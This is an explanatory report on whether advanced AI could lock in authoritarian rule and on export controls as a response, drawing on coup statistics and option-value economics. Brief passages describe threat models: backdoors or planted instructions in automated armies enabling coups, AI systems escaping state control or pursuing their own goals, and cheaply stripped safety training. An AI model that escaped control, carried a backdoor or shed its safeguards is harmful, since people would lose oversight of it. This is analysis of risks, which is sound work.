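# Advanced AI in authoritarian states and the case for controlling its spread

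## The worry, the argument and the terms it uses

Some researchers, officials and AI companies fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could let authoritarian governments hold power far longer than any has before, perhaps permanently. Many of them add that AI capability can't be taken back once other states have it. They conclude that the United States and its allies should limit its spread early, mainly through export controls and agreements between states. The United States took such a step in October 2022, when it imposed its first sweeping controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review article critical of that policy, traces how the debate in 2021 and 2022 began with the misuse of advanced AI in general and then narrowed to China as an authoritarian state.

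The fear starts from the fact that rulers need police and soldiers to carry out repression, and some refuse. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that this dependence limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, and that AI could remove the limit.

### Which states the term covers

An authoritarian state is one whose people cannot remove their rulers in free elections, and whose rulers face no check from independent courts and press. Very different regimes fit that description. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates how democratic countries are, divides autocracies into two types. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that are neither free nor fair, while closed autocracies hold no meaningful multiparty elections. Russia is an electoral autocracy. China and Saudi Arabia are both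 closed autocracies, though a party rules China and a family rules Saudi Arabia.

In its *Democracy Report 2026* the institute counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people, about 6 billion, living in autocracies. Re: Russia, a political analysis site, reports that 57 of the autocracies were electoral, with 3.8 billion inhabitants, and 35 were closed, with 2.3 billion. The ratings are expert judgements supplied by around 4,200 scholars and country specialists, according to the University of Technology Sydney's summary, *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026). A country near a boundary may therefore change category without much changing on the ground.

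The differences among authoritarian states matter because their rulers lose power in different ways. An electoral autocrat can misjudge the public and lose a vote, while a ruling family may have more to fear from a coup or a quarrel among its own members. A camera network that identifies protesters is less useful against rivals within the family.

### The technical terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time, and may be ordinary a year later. Training one takes a great deal of compute, meaning processing power from advanced chips. Using one takes compute too, because every answer requires some calculation. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run or alter the model without asking the developer.

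Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers and customers send requests there, so the developer can refuse a request or shut down an account. Companies disagree about which approach is better. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, places Anthropic and OpenAI on the closed side and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face on the open side.

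Even if a model's weights are kept secret, other developers can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They need only a large number of the model's answers, and Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese laboratories of collecting them through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending goods, software or know-how to certain countries or users. In AI, the main controls apply to advanced chips and the machines that make them. A company can sometimes avoid importing chips through remote access, which means renting chips in a data centre abroad and using them over a network. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses a new American rule that restricts remote access for China.

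This report also distinguishes spread from adoption, because many authors use "diffusion" for both. Spread means that more states or groups gain the ability to build or run advanced AI. Adoption means that an economy, an army or an administration puts the technology to use. When Amodei writes of slow diffusion, he means adoption, since his point is that businesses take time to put AI to work. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) uses "strategy of diffusion" for a form of spread, a policy of exporting American AI quickly and widely. An interior ministry may have a powerful model for years before its police use it well, while a state with second-rate models may build them into every government office. Export controls act directly on spread and only indirectly on adoption.

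### Where advanced AI is now

In December 2026 the strongest models are American. China is the only authoritarian state with laboratories near the frontier, and its best models trail by some months. The Gulf monarchies, chiefly Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, have capital and energy to offer and buy chips and data centres. Amodei points out that a large data centre lets a government run frontier AI at scale but does not give it the ability to advance the frontier. Progress has also quickened, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) Amodei attributes a sharp acceleration since about the summer mainly to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), an analysis of American technology controls by the research firm Rhodium Group, says that the full form, in which models build their successors without human help, is not yet possible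 but may be near.

### The argument in five premises

The case for limiting the spread of advanced AI has five premises:

1. AI makes authoritarian rule more durable.
2. That durability could become permanent.
3. Nobody can recall AI capability once it has spread.
4. Controls can slow or limit the spread.
5. The controls cost less than the loss they avert.

The conclusion is that states should act early to limit the spread of advanced AI to authoritarian governments. The two instruments are export controls, which are the main one, and agreements between states, which depend on verification, meaning ways for one state to check that another is complying.

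The case for acting early rests on what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known when one of the options is irreversible. A government that withholds a model's weights this year can release them next year, but it cannot take them back once they are out. Under uncertainty, this favours waiting, though how strongly depends on what would be lost by waiting.

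Observation can partly test the premise that AI makes authoritarian rule more durable. Researchers can statistically compare places where governments bought surveillance systems with places where they did not, and they can examine the systems in use. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares such systems across regimes, found recurring features that further authoritarian control, including merged mass data and gaps in oversight. It also found that these features do not necessarily depend on accurate or advanced AI. These findings support the claim that AI can serve repression, but they weaken the link between repression and frontier chips. A government that needs only cameras and a well-integrated database may lose little if it cannot buy the best processors.

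The evidence that AI could make a regime permanent is theoretical, since no data set can show permanence. It consists of an account of how regimes have ended and of whether AI could block each of those endings. The usual term is lock-in, which means a state of affairs so stable that it lasts indefinitely or almost so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes one mechanism. Rulers would find it much easier to secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters than from human ones, and a regime staffed by such supporters could outlast its founders. The reasoning is coherent, but it concerns AI systems far more capable than any that governments use today, and history offers only loose comparisons.

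Researchers have measured how quickly other laboratories match a new model, how many people download open weights and how easily users strip out safeguards, all of which bear on whether a capability can be recalled. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of compute. Developers have since tried to make models resistant to such tampering, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges the real-world effect of these defences uncertain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that the risks of open-weight models spread irreversibly once developers release the weights.

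The premise that spread is irreversible is strongest for weights, which cost almost nothing to copy. A seller can hardly get chips back, but chips age, and their owner will want newer ones. Remote access is the easiest to end, since the data centre's operator can close the account. The term "AI capability" therefore covers things that vary a good deal in how reversible their spread is.

The record of chip controls since 2022 and the history of earlier technologies offer evidence on whether controls can limit the spread of advanced AI. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that export controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Rhodium Group estimates that robust enforcement would raise America's compute advantage over China from six times to twelve times in 2027.

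The value of a delay depends on how quickly advanced AI would shift the balance of power, which is disputed. If full recursive self-improvement gives the first country to reach it a decisive lead, a delay of a few months may determine which country that is, but it matters little if the effects arrive gradually. The scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Winter-Levy cites, give a reason to expect gradual effects: general-purpose technologies such as electricity have historically shifted the balance of power slowly, through wide use across an economy.

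The drawbacks of controls are fairly concrete. Winter-Levy lists lost sales, a stronger incentive for other countries to build their own chip industries, and resentment among the states that are shut out. He mentions that American controls on commercial satellites may have helped rival space industries grow. These drawbacks have to be weighed against the risk of permanent tyranny over a large part of humanity, but nobody knows how likely that is or can put a monetary value on it. Someone who puts the probability at one in ten will accept almost any commercial loss, while someone who puts it at one in a million will want controls to have a benefit that doesn't depend on that risk, such as a military one.

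### Two things that may be impossible to undo

The argument includes two claims of irreversibility, one about regimes and one about the spread of AI. Either can be true without the other, though they are easy to confuse.

A regime could lock itself in even if the technology never spread. If one state built the decisive systems at home, guarded the weights and shared nothing, its citizens would not be any freer just because other countries lacked a copy. That state might even have been a democracy when it started building them.

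The spread of advanced AI could be permanent even if no regime is. If powerful open-weight models are on computers in every country, no government can recall them. Rulers might still lose wars, elections and the support of their generals much as before, and their opponents would have the models too.

Both could also be true at once. Amodei describes a world like that of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers have their own advanced AI and none can overpower the others, but each can repress its own population. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a balance of power would protect freedom, because it would protect states from one another without protecting people from their own governments.

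How useful a control is depends on which of these combinations holds. If spread is permanent but regimes are not, a mistaken sale strengthens a bad government for a time. If regimes can become permanent but suppliers can still cut off chips or access, exporting governments can wait, provided they act before a regime becomes permanent. An early mistake has permanent effects only if both the spread and the regime are permanent. Permanent spread also limits what controls can do, because they come too late for any capability that has already spread.

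### Who takes which side

Supporters of control want to keep the best chips and models from authoritarian states, above all China. Supporters of wide sales want as many countries as possible to depend on American technology, and expect restrictions to speed up the growth of China's own industry. Supporters of adaptation expect AI to spread whatever governments do, and would focus on defences against its misuse. People who fear concentrated power in any state see the same danger in a democratic government or a company that commands advanced AI with few people to restrain it.

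Anthropic is the most prominent company in the control camp. It competes with Chinese laboratories and so stands to gain from the controls it recommends, but some supporters of controls have no model to sell. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Scissors and Wong accuse Washington of protecting loopholes that China can exploit. Jensen Huang, the best-known advocate of selling widely, led the chipmaker Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, according to CBS News (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair*, 2026). Adaptation has fewer organised supporters, though the Singapore Consensus comes close to supporting it by warning that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public.

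Events in the United States have strengthened the fear of concentrated power. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes a rapid concentration of powers in the presidency and places American democracy back at its 1965 level. Controls on AI can also concentrate power, since whoever polices the world's chip supply holds considerable power.

People combine these positions. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest danger, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies like his own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Winter-Levy describes another combination, a strategy of leverage in which Washington sells AI technology in return for security measures or political concessions.

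Some critics doubt that authoritarianism is the real issue. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, observes that almost every American lawmaker opposes chip sales to Chinese companies, and suspects that the motive is to protect American economic dominance. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues that authoritarian rule is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others. This is a reasonable objection to predictions of conquest, but it does not answer the fear of permanent rule, because the regime's own subjects have the most to lose from that, as Amodei says of the Chinese people.

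## How AI could make authoritarian rule permanent

Authoritarian regimes end in four main ways: the public revolts, members of the elite turn on the ruler, a successor changes course, or a foreign power defeats the state. Writers on lock-in argue that advanced AI could prevent all four, which could let a regime last indefinitely. George Orwell had already listed four such dangers to a ruling group in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where he wrote that a group able to guard against them all would stay in power permanently. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes that passage in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

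### Caplan's argument and the estimates

Caplan writes about totalitarian states, a narrower group than authoritarian ones. A totalitarian government tries to remake its subjects' behaviour through an all-embracing ideology and police terror. The main examples of the twentieth century did not last long. Caplan asks whether they were bound to fail or were merely unlucky, and leans towards bad luck. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and Communist rule was very secure while they were starving millions of people to death. Change came under their successors, when Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms ran out of control.

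Caplan argues that the successors of totalitarian leaders softened largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent that comparison by isolating itself, as North Korea has done, but it then learns little from abroad and falls behind its rivals. He concludes that totalitarianism would be much more stable if no free countries remained, because no rival could overtake a stagnant world government. Ordinary authoritarian states face only a mild version of this dilemma, since many offer their people reasonable prosperity and can tolerate contact with the outside world.

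Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years at 5%. The chance drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality changes his estimate much less, to 3% if parents are free to decide how to use it and to 10% if governments regulate it extensively.

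Caplan's chapter mentions AI only in passing. He considers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest. He finds this highly implausible because modern communications would prevent the leading country from keeping its monopoly for long enough. On this reasoning, the spread of AI between states protects against a single world ruler, even though it gives more governments the means of repression. This reasoning counts against controls, although the proposed controls would still leave several democracies with the technology.

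80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, applies the argument to AI in an overview of stable totalitarianism. Such a regime would have to emerge, come to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself. The organisation roughly estimates the chance of this over about the next century at below 1%. It gives a dictator who has the technical means, and tries to use them, a 5% chance of success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. Its overall estimate is not far from Caplan's 5% over a thousand years, which averages about half a percent a century. Caplan and 80,000 Hours both admit that their figures are guesses. The blog Cold Takes defends the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but its post *Weak point in "most important century"* concedes that the blog's main discussion of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy".

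### How dictators have lost power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik studied authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or handed over power under their country's own rules, for example after an election or within a ruling family. Of the remaining 316, he could establish how 303 lost power. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

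Svolik calls every forced removal by an insider a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. Other researchers define the term differently and get different totals. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, using another dataset, reports that coups accounted for more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015. That share may be falling. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue that popular protest is becoming a more common way for autocrats to fall, and they attribute part of the decline in coups to Western powers' changed priorities after the Cold War.

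The figures count leaders rather than regimes, which matters for lock-in. Leonid Brezhnev's removal of Khrushchev in 1964 is one of the 205 coups, but the Communist Party ruled for another 27 years. Uprisings are more likely to bring down the whole system, so they probably account for a larger share of regime endings than of leaders' exits. Even so, the data indicate that AI would help a ruler most by securing the obedience of ministers, generals and secret policemen. That would address the cause of about two-thirds of the removals, compared with about a fifth for watching the public.

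### Revolt

Revolts often succeed because the people whose job is to suppress them stop doing it. In December 1989 the Romanian government called a rally in Bucharest, and the crowd turned against the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. Svolik recounts that Ceaușescu first promised higher salaries to the crowd of roughly 100,000, then ordered the security forces to disperse it. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest.

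A government could use AI, such as facial recognition, to keep such a crowd from gathering, and could also use AI to disperse it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence over their institutions, suggests that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it could exert any pressure. If the crowd formed anyway, autonomous units would carry out the kind of order that Romanian soldiers refused.

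Caplan doubts that better surveillance of the public would make totalitarian regimes last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its population in fear without mass video surveillance, by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The people who endangered the regime were party members who hid their doubts, and street cameras do not reveal such people.

The possibility of revolt also affects how rulers govern. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) argues that leaders liberalise when the public is the greater threat to them and tighten their rule when the elite is. The paper tests this by comparing estimated risks of revolution and coup with later changes in institutions. If the argument is right, a government that no longer fears its public loses an important reason to make concessions. Surveillance might then make a regime considerably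 harsher even if it did little to prolong its rule.

### Coups and elite splits

No court in a dictatorship can make the ruler keep a bargain with his allies, so their only real protection is the threat to remove him. Svolik describes how a ruler can weaken that threat. He takes a little more power, and his allies don't resist because they are unsure whether a rebellion would succeed. After several such gains, he may be too powerful for them to remove. Few rulers manage this, but Stalin, Fidel Castro and Saddam Hussein did. Such rulers tend to stay in power for a long time, and their inner circle rarely removes them. Stalin ruled until he died of a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam, and an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi.

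Loyal AI could make it common for dictators to rule without depending on supporters, which is rare today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a dictator whose army, police and civil service ran on AI that followed his commands would no longer need the people who can now abandon him. Human security forces can refuse orders, overthrow a government or stand aside while others overthrow it, and *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that automation weakens the last two restraints. Automation also removes a restraint that comes from family ties, because a government cannot safely do too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits its police and soldiers.

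Rulers may be able to do without officials some time before they can do without riot police, because software can take over paperwork before robots can control a crowd. Surveillance could help rulers manage the people they still need. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions tests of AI for lie detection. A reliable lie detector would be more valuable to a ruler in the ministries than on the streets, since it could find the sceptics Caplan worries about.

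Automated forces still need people to build, supply and maintain them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose control of their AI systems, applies Svolik's work to this problem and observes that AI increases what the state can do while making its leader dependent on agents and providers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself warns that automated armies could make coups more likely, through backdoors, instructions that insiders plant, or cyberattacks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that an AI-enabled coup would need far fewer conspirators than a traditional one, which is a danger for elected governments too. An engineer with the right access might not have to recruit anyone, and so would avoid the risk a general takes when he plots against a dictator with other officers, any of whom may inform on him.

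A ruler can protect himself by dividing access to his AI systems among several people, but he then depends on them and must still share power, though with fewer people than before. If he rents his models from a foreign company, he depends on that company too. Loyal AI would therefore greatly reduce the number of people who could remove a ruler, but some would remain unless he could check the systems himself.

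### Succession

Caplan considers two ways a regime could use technology to manage succession. It could postpone succession with medicine, and Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition forever. The regime could also control who rises to power by screening future leaders with brain scans or genetic tests. Advanced AI offers a third way, by preserving the ruler's goals after his death.

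A regime could store a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that its loyalty did not drift over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to constitutions and scriptures, which have helped institutions survive for centuries because people can copy a text unchanged. 80,000 Hours extends the idea to a system that controls the army, the surveillance network and the state's cyberweapons, and keeps pursuing a dictator's goals after he is dead.

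80,000 Hours calls *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, the most extensive discussion of this possibility it has seen. The report argues that digital storage with error correction can preserve a detailed specification of someone's values for an extremely long time. Artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) could then apply that specification to situations its author never foresaw, whereas a written constitution needs human judges to apply it. Institutions built on such AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years unless an outside force stopped them.

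The storage step is easier to accept than the second step, which assumes that developers can give an AI system the goals they intend and confirm that they have done so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that this problem has no widely agreed solution. The ruler's heirs could also disregard his wishes, as Stalin's successors did even though they knew what he had wanted. The AI could hold them to those wishes only if it already commanded the forces needed to make them obey, so the ruler would have to hand over that command while he was still alive. He may hesitate to give an AI such power after spending decades keeping it from everyone else.

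Succession can also change a regime without ending it. Caplan describes China as moving from totalitarian to authoritarian rule after Mao's death while remaining a dictatorship. Locking in Mao's values would have prevented Deng's reforms, but one-party rule could be locked in without preventing them.

### Defeat from outside

Foreign intervention accounts for only 16 of Svolik's 303 cases, but it ended Nazi Germany, which had no serious internal opposition. AI could protect a regime from intervention by making it stronger than its rivals. 80,000 Hours describes a state that coordinates its armies with AI, disables enemy equipment through cyberattacks and speeds up its own weapons research. The threat alone might make other governments give way. The state could then monitor other countries' technical progress and attack any that began to catch up.

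Economic growth could produce the same result more slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that AI could set off very rapid industrial expansion, and that authoritarian countries might expand faster because they can force higher savings and ignore environmental rules. In that case, power could shift away from democracies, perhaps decisively, without a war.

However, a regime can be safe from invasion without dominating the world. Nuclear weapons already make an attack on Russia, China or North Korea extremely dangerous. AI would add less to these states' protection against conquest than to that of a dictatorship without nuclear weapons.

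### The arithmetic of survival

An example with invented numbers shows how the four causes combine. Suppose a regime has a 2% chance of collapsing in any given year. Its chance of surviving one year is 0.98, so its chance of surviving a hundred years is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. If the yearly chance of collapse is 0.2%, the regime has about an 82% chance of lasting a century.

We assume that coups and elite splits contribute 1 percentage point of the 2%, revolt 0.4, succession 0.4 and outside defeat 0.2. The table shows what happens when AI removes some of these causes completely.

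| Causes removed | Yearly risk left | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 13% | Practically zero |
| Revolt | 1.6% | 20% | Practically zero |
| Coups and elite splits | 1.0% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Revolt, coups and elite splits | 0.6% | 55% | 0.2% |
| Everything except outside defeat | 0.2% | 82% | 14% |

Perfect control of the public raises the regime's chance of lasting a century only from 13% to 20%. Removing the largest cause of collapse still leaves it more likely than not to fall within the century. Even a regime whose only remaining risk is foreign defeat will probably not last a thousand years. To have a 50% chance of lasting that long, it would have to keep its total yearly risk of collapse below about 0.07%.

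The calculation assumes that the risks stay constant and do not affect one another, but real risks change and interact. In Romania, the uprising and the army's defection were parts of the same event, so forces that never defect would reduce the risk of revolt as well as the risk of a coup. Loyal enforcers are therefore worth more to a regime than the table suggests. Reducing one risk can also increase another, as when opponents who can no longer demonstrate look for allies inside the regime.

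The example separates two premises of the case for controls, that AI could make authoritarian rule more durable and that it could make it permanent. AI could add to durability by weakening one or two of the causes that end regimes, which might give many regimes decades more. Permanence requires almost eliminating every cause and preventing any from returning. The distinction offers little comfort to people living under such a regime, since a century exceeds nearly everyone's lifetime, but it matters a great deal to an argument that depends on an infinite or near-infinite loss.

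### Misinformed rulers

Rulers who punish people for bringing bad news tend to stop receiving it. Caplan gives the example of Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan writes that in a totalitarian state, drawing attention to a looming disaster comes close to dissent.

In *Spirals of Delusion*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI may worsen an authoritarian government's understanding of what its subjects think. AI appears to offer such a government a substitute for surveys, open debate and elections, but a system that learns from censored speech and fearful behaviour will reflect the regime's own beliefs back to it. Biased algorithms also exist in democracies, but there the people they harm can protest and seek redress. In an autocracy, much of the bias is likely to remain invisible, especially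 to those at the top.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* formally models how repression can lead a rational dictator into bad decisions. Repression lowers the immediate threat to him but raises what he stands to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, which makes serious mistakes more likely. Repression and bad decisions then reinforce each other, even in autocracies with well-developed institutions.

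AI could ease the dictator's trade-off between loyalty and competence. He faces that trade-off because a capable minister is also a capable rival, but an AI adviser might be highly competent and have no ambitions of its own. It would still need accurate information and a ruler willing to hear unwelcome answers, and developers whose careers depend on pleasing him might train it not to give such answers.

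Bad information also does not reliably shorten a regime's life. Mao's Great Leap Forward killed about 30 million people, according to Caplan, yet he remained in power until his death. Errors are more dangerous to a regime when they bring a stronger enemy into a war, as Hitler's declaration of war on the United States did. The objection by Farrell and colleagues therefore gives more reason to think that AI could make dictators more reckless than to think that it would make them fall sooner.

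### Systems that rulers cannot control

Rulers can use AI to make their rule permanent only if they control the AI. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) expects autonomous systems to escape state control, and considers authoritarian states as vulnerable as democracies. He argues that as governments build AI into surveillance, defence and administration, they come to depend on processes they cannot govern by law or command.

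His argument is broad and rests on legal theory, with little evidence about particular systems, but the specific risk of a fatal malfunction or hijacking is easy to add to the calculation. Suppose AI removes every cause of collapse except outside defeat, but the automated forces add a 0.5% yearly risk of such a failure. The total yearly risk then rises from 0.2% to 0.7%, and the regime's chance of lasting a century falls from 82% to about 50%. A regime that relies on a single model for its army, police and administration would be particularly exposed, because one flaw could affect all three.

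This objection gives more reason to doubt that a particular dictator would stay in power than to expect that his subjects would become free. A hijacker could take over the same apparatus, and an AI system that pursued its own goals would have no obvious reason to hold elections.

### Stagnation and rival states

Dictatorships that isolate themselves have usually grown slowly and fallen behind other countries. AI could reduce that disadvantage. If automated researchers supply new ideas and automated factories supply goods, a government depends less on an educated and well-travelled population, the group that produced the disillusioned successors Caplan describes. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a related possibility, in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely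 but extreme outcome, and considers a world of abundance and unprecedented freedom possible as well.

The objection from stagnation depends on rival states, because a regime that lags behind is in danger only if another state is ahead. Caplan's 0.1% estimate for a world that keeps its present number of countries relies heavily on such rivals. But the rivals have to be free. Caplan thinks a world divided among three totalitarian powers, as in Orwell's novel, could be stable. No elite would see a better society abroad, each state would only have to keep pace with other stagnant ones, and permanent hostility would sustain ideological fervour. The main danger to all three would be a breakaway country that liberalised and made the others look bad.

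## Why a step that cannot be undone calls for caution

Governments have to decide whether to let advanced AI spread, and nobody yet knows how far it would prolong authoritarian rule. In the 1970s, economists studying land and forests developed a theory for choices like this, in which one option is permanent and the relevant facts become known later. The theory shows when the benefits of waiting outweigh the drawbacks.

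### Option value

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who doesn't know what a forest will be worth may compare the road's value with the forest's expected value, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. Henry proved that this shortcut leads to irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. The shortcut treats both options as final, but a city that keeps its forest can still build the road later.

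Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the same problem for the development of land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated their model in its simplest form. It has two periods, and development in the first rules out preservation in the second. Let D be the second-period value of development and P that of preservation, with both unknown at the start. If a planner has kept the land and learns both values before choosing again, the expected value is E[max(D, P)], the average of whichever option turns out better. Without that information, it is only max(E[D], E[P]), the better of the two averages. The first amount is never smaller than the second, and the difference is the option value.

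An irreversible step can still be justified after accounting for option value. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, add that a properly structured analysis of the decision already includes option value, so it is not a separate benefit. Adding it to the full value of waiting would therefore count it twice.

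The size of option value varies a good deal. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. It also describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, in which the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what people would pay on average for the improvement.

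### A worked example

Suppose the spread of an AI technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if it is harmless. With probability 0.2, it proves harmful in the second period and causes a loss of 100 instead. A government that holds it back in the first period finds out in time whether it is harmful.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Spread now | 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 | −2 |
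| Never spread | No benefit and no harm | 0 |
| Wait, then spread only if harmless | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |

Waiting gives up the first period's benefit of 10 but avoids an expected loss of 20. Without new information, spreading in the second period would have an expected value of 8 − 20 = −12, so a government that had waited would have to refuse and would get 0. New information raises the value of waiting from 0 to 8, an increase known as the option value.

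The result depends on the probability of harm, p. Letting the technology spread now is worth 20 − 110p and waiting is worth 10 − 10p, so the two are equal at p = 0.1. A government that puts the chance of harm below one in ten should let the technology spread now, even though it can never reverse the spread.

Real controls sometimes leak, and they have a cost. Let q be the probability that the technology gets out despite the controls, and c the cost of the controls. A leak does damage only if the technology is harmful, so leaks reduce the expected value of waiting by 20q. Waiting is worth 8 − 20q − c, which beats spreading the technology now only when 20q + c is below 10. Controls that cost nothing are therefore worthwhile if they leak less than half the time, while controls that cost 6 must leak less than one time in five.

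### What the delay must teach

The government in the example learns the truth for certain. Suppose instead that its test never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses a harmful technology. If the test catches nine in ten harmful technologies, the missed cases lower the average value of waiting from 8 to 6. If it catches only six in ten, they lower it to zero, and the government might as well refuse outright. A delay has option value only if the knowledge it brings could change the decision.

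A government that expects to learn nothing should still hold this technology back, because doing so yields 0 rather than −2, but its controls then have very little room for error. A leak leaves it 12 worse off on average, so even controls with no other drawbacks must leak less than one time in six.

Knowledge can come from separate research or from the irreversible step itself. In Fisher and Hanemann's examples, an oil company can find out whether there is oil under the seabed only by drilling, whereas biologists can study the medical uses of a forest's rare plants without anyone clearing the forest. If development is the only way to learn, the case for doing some of it becomes stronger. Charlier finds in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the usual argument for caution can disappear when new information comes only from an irreversible commitment.

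A small trial may be enough to learn from, however. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how firms adopt AI and includes a limited pilot as an alternative to committing or waiting. A firm that runs a pilot learns how to use the technology and can still decide not to adopt it.

Researchers can test a model's abilities in a laboratory without selling it to an authoritarian state's interior ministry, but they can't fully learn there what the ministry would do with it. A supplier could learn more by selling limited access to a hosted model and watching how customers use it, though this would reveal less about a security service that hides its purposes than about an ordinary business.

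In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the sociologist David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but cannot yet predict its effects on society. By the time the need for change is clear, he wrote, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this loss of control to groups that have grown up around a technology and have an interest in its continuing. A chipmaker with large sales in a country, for example, has a reason to oppose any later restriction.

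Collingridge's dilemma weakens the argument for waiting as well as the argument for spreading. If a technology's effects appear only in use, a government that keeps it out of use may know little more after the delay than before it. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that this is not a true dilemma. It is certainly less severe when people have some knowledge early and keep some control late, as is more usual. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes to improve early knowledge by mapping possible technologies and their dangers in advance.

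Early knowledge can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when a pause in AI development should come. In one version, half of what researchers learn about safety remains useful after capability rises by one unit, and a quarter after two. Pausing now can reduce risk over more of the development still to come, but what researchers learn in a later pause applies better to the more dangerous models. For controls on spread, this means that researchers who spend a year studying today's models may learn less than expected about the models a government will want to buy at the end of it.

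### Whether the controls hold

Restricting access to a model helps only if it delays the right people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a similar one. A state agency may be able to steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign alternative. People with fewer resources often lack those routes, so in a dictatorship a restriction may stop the opposition but not the security service.

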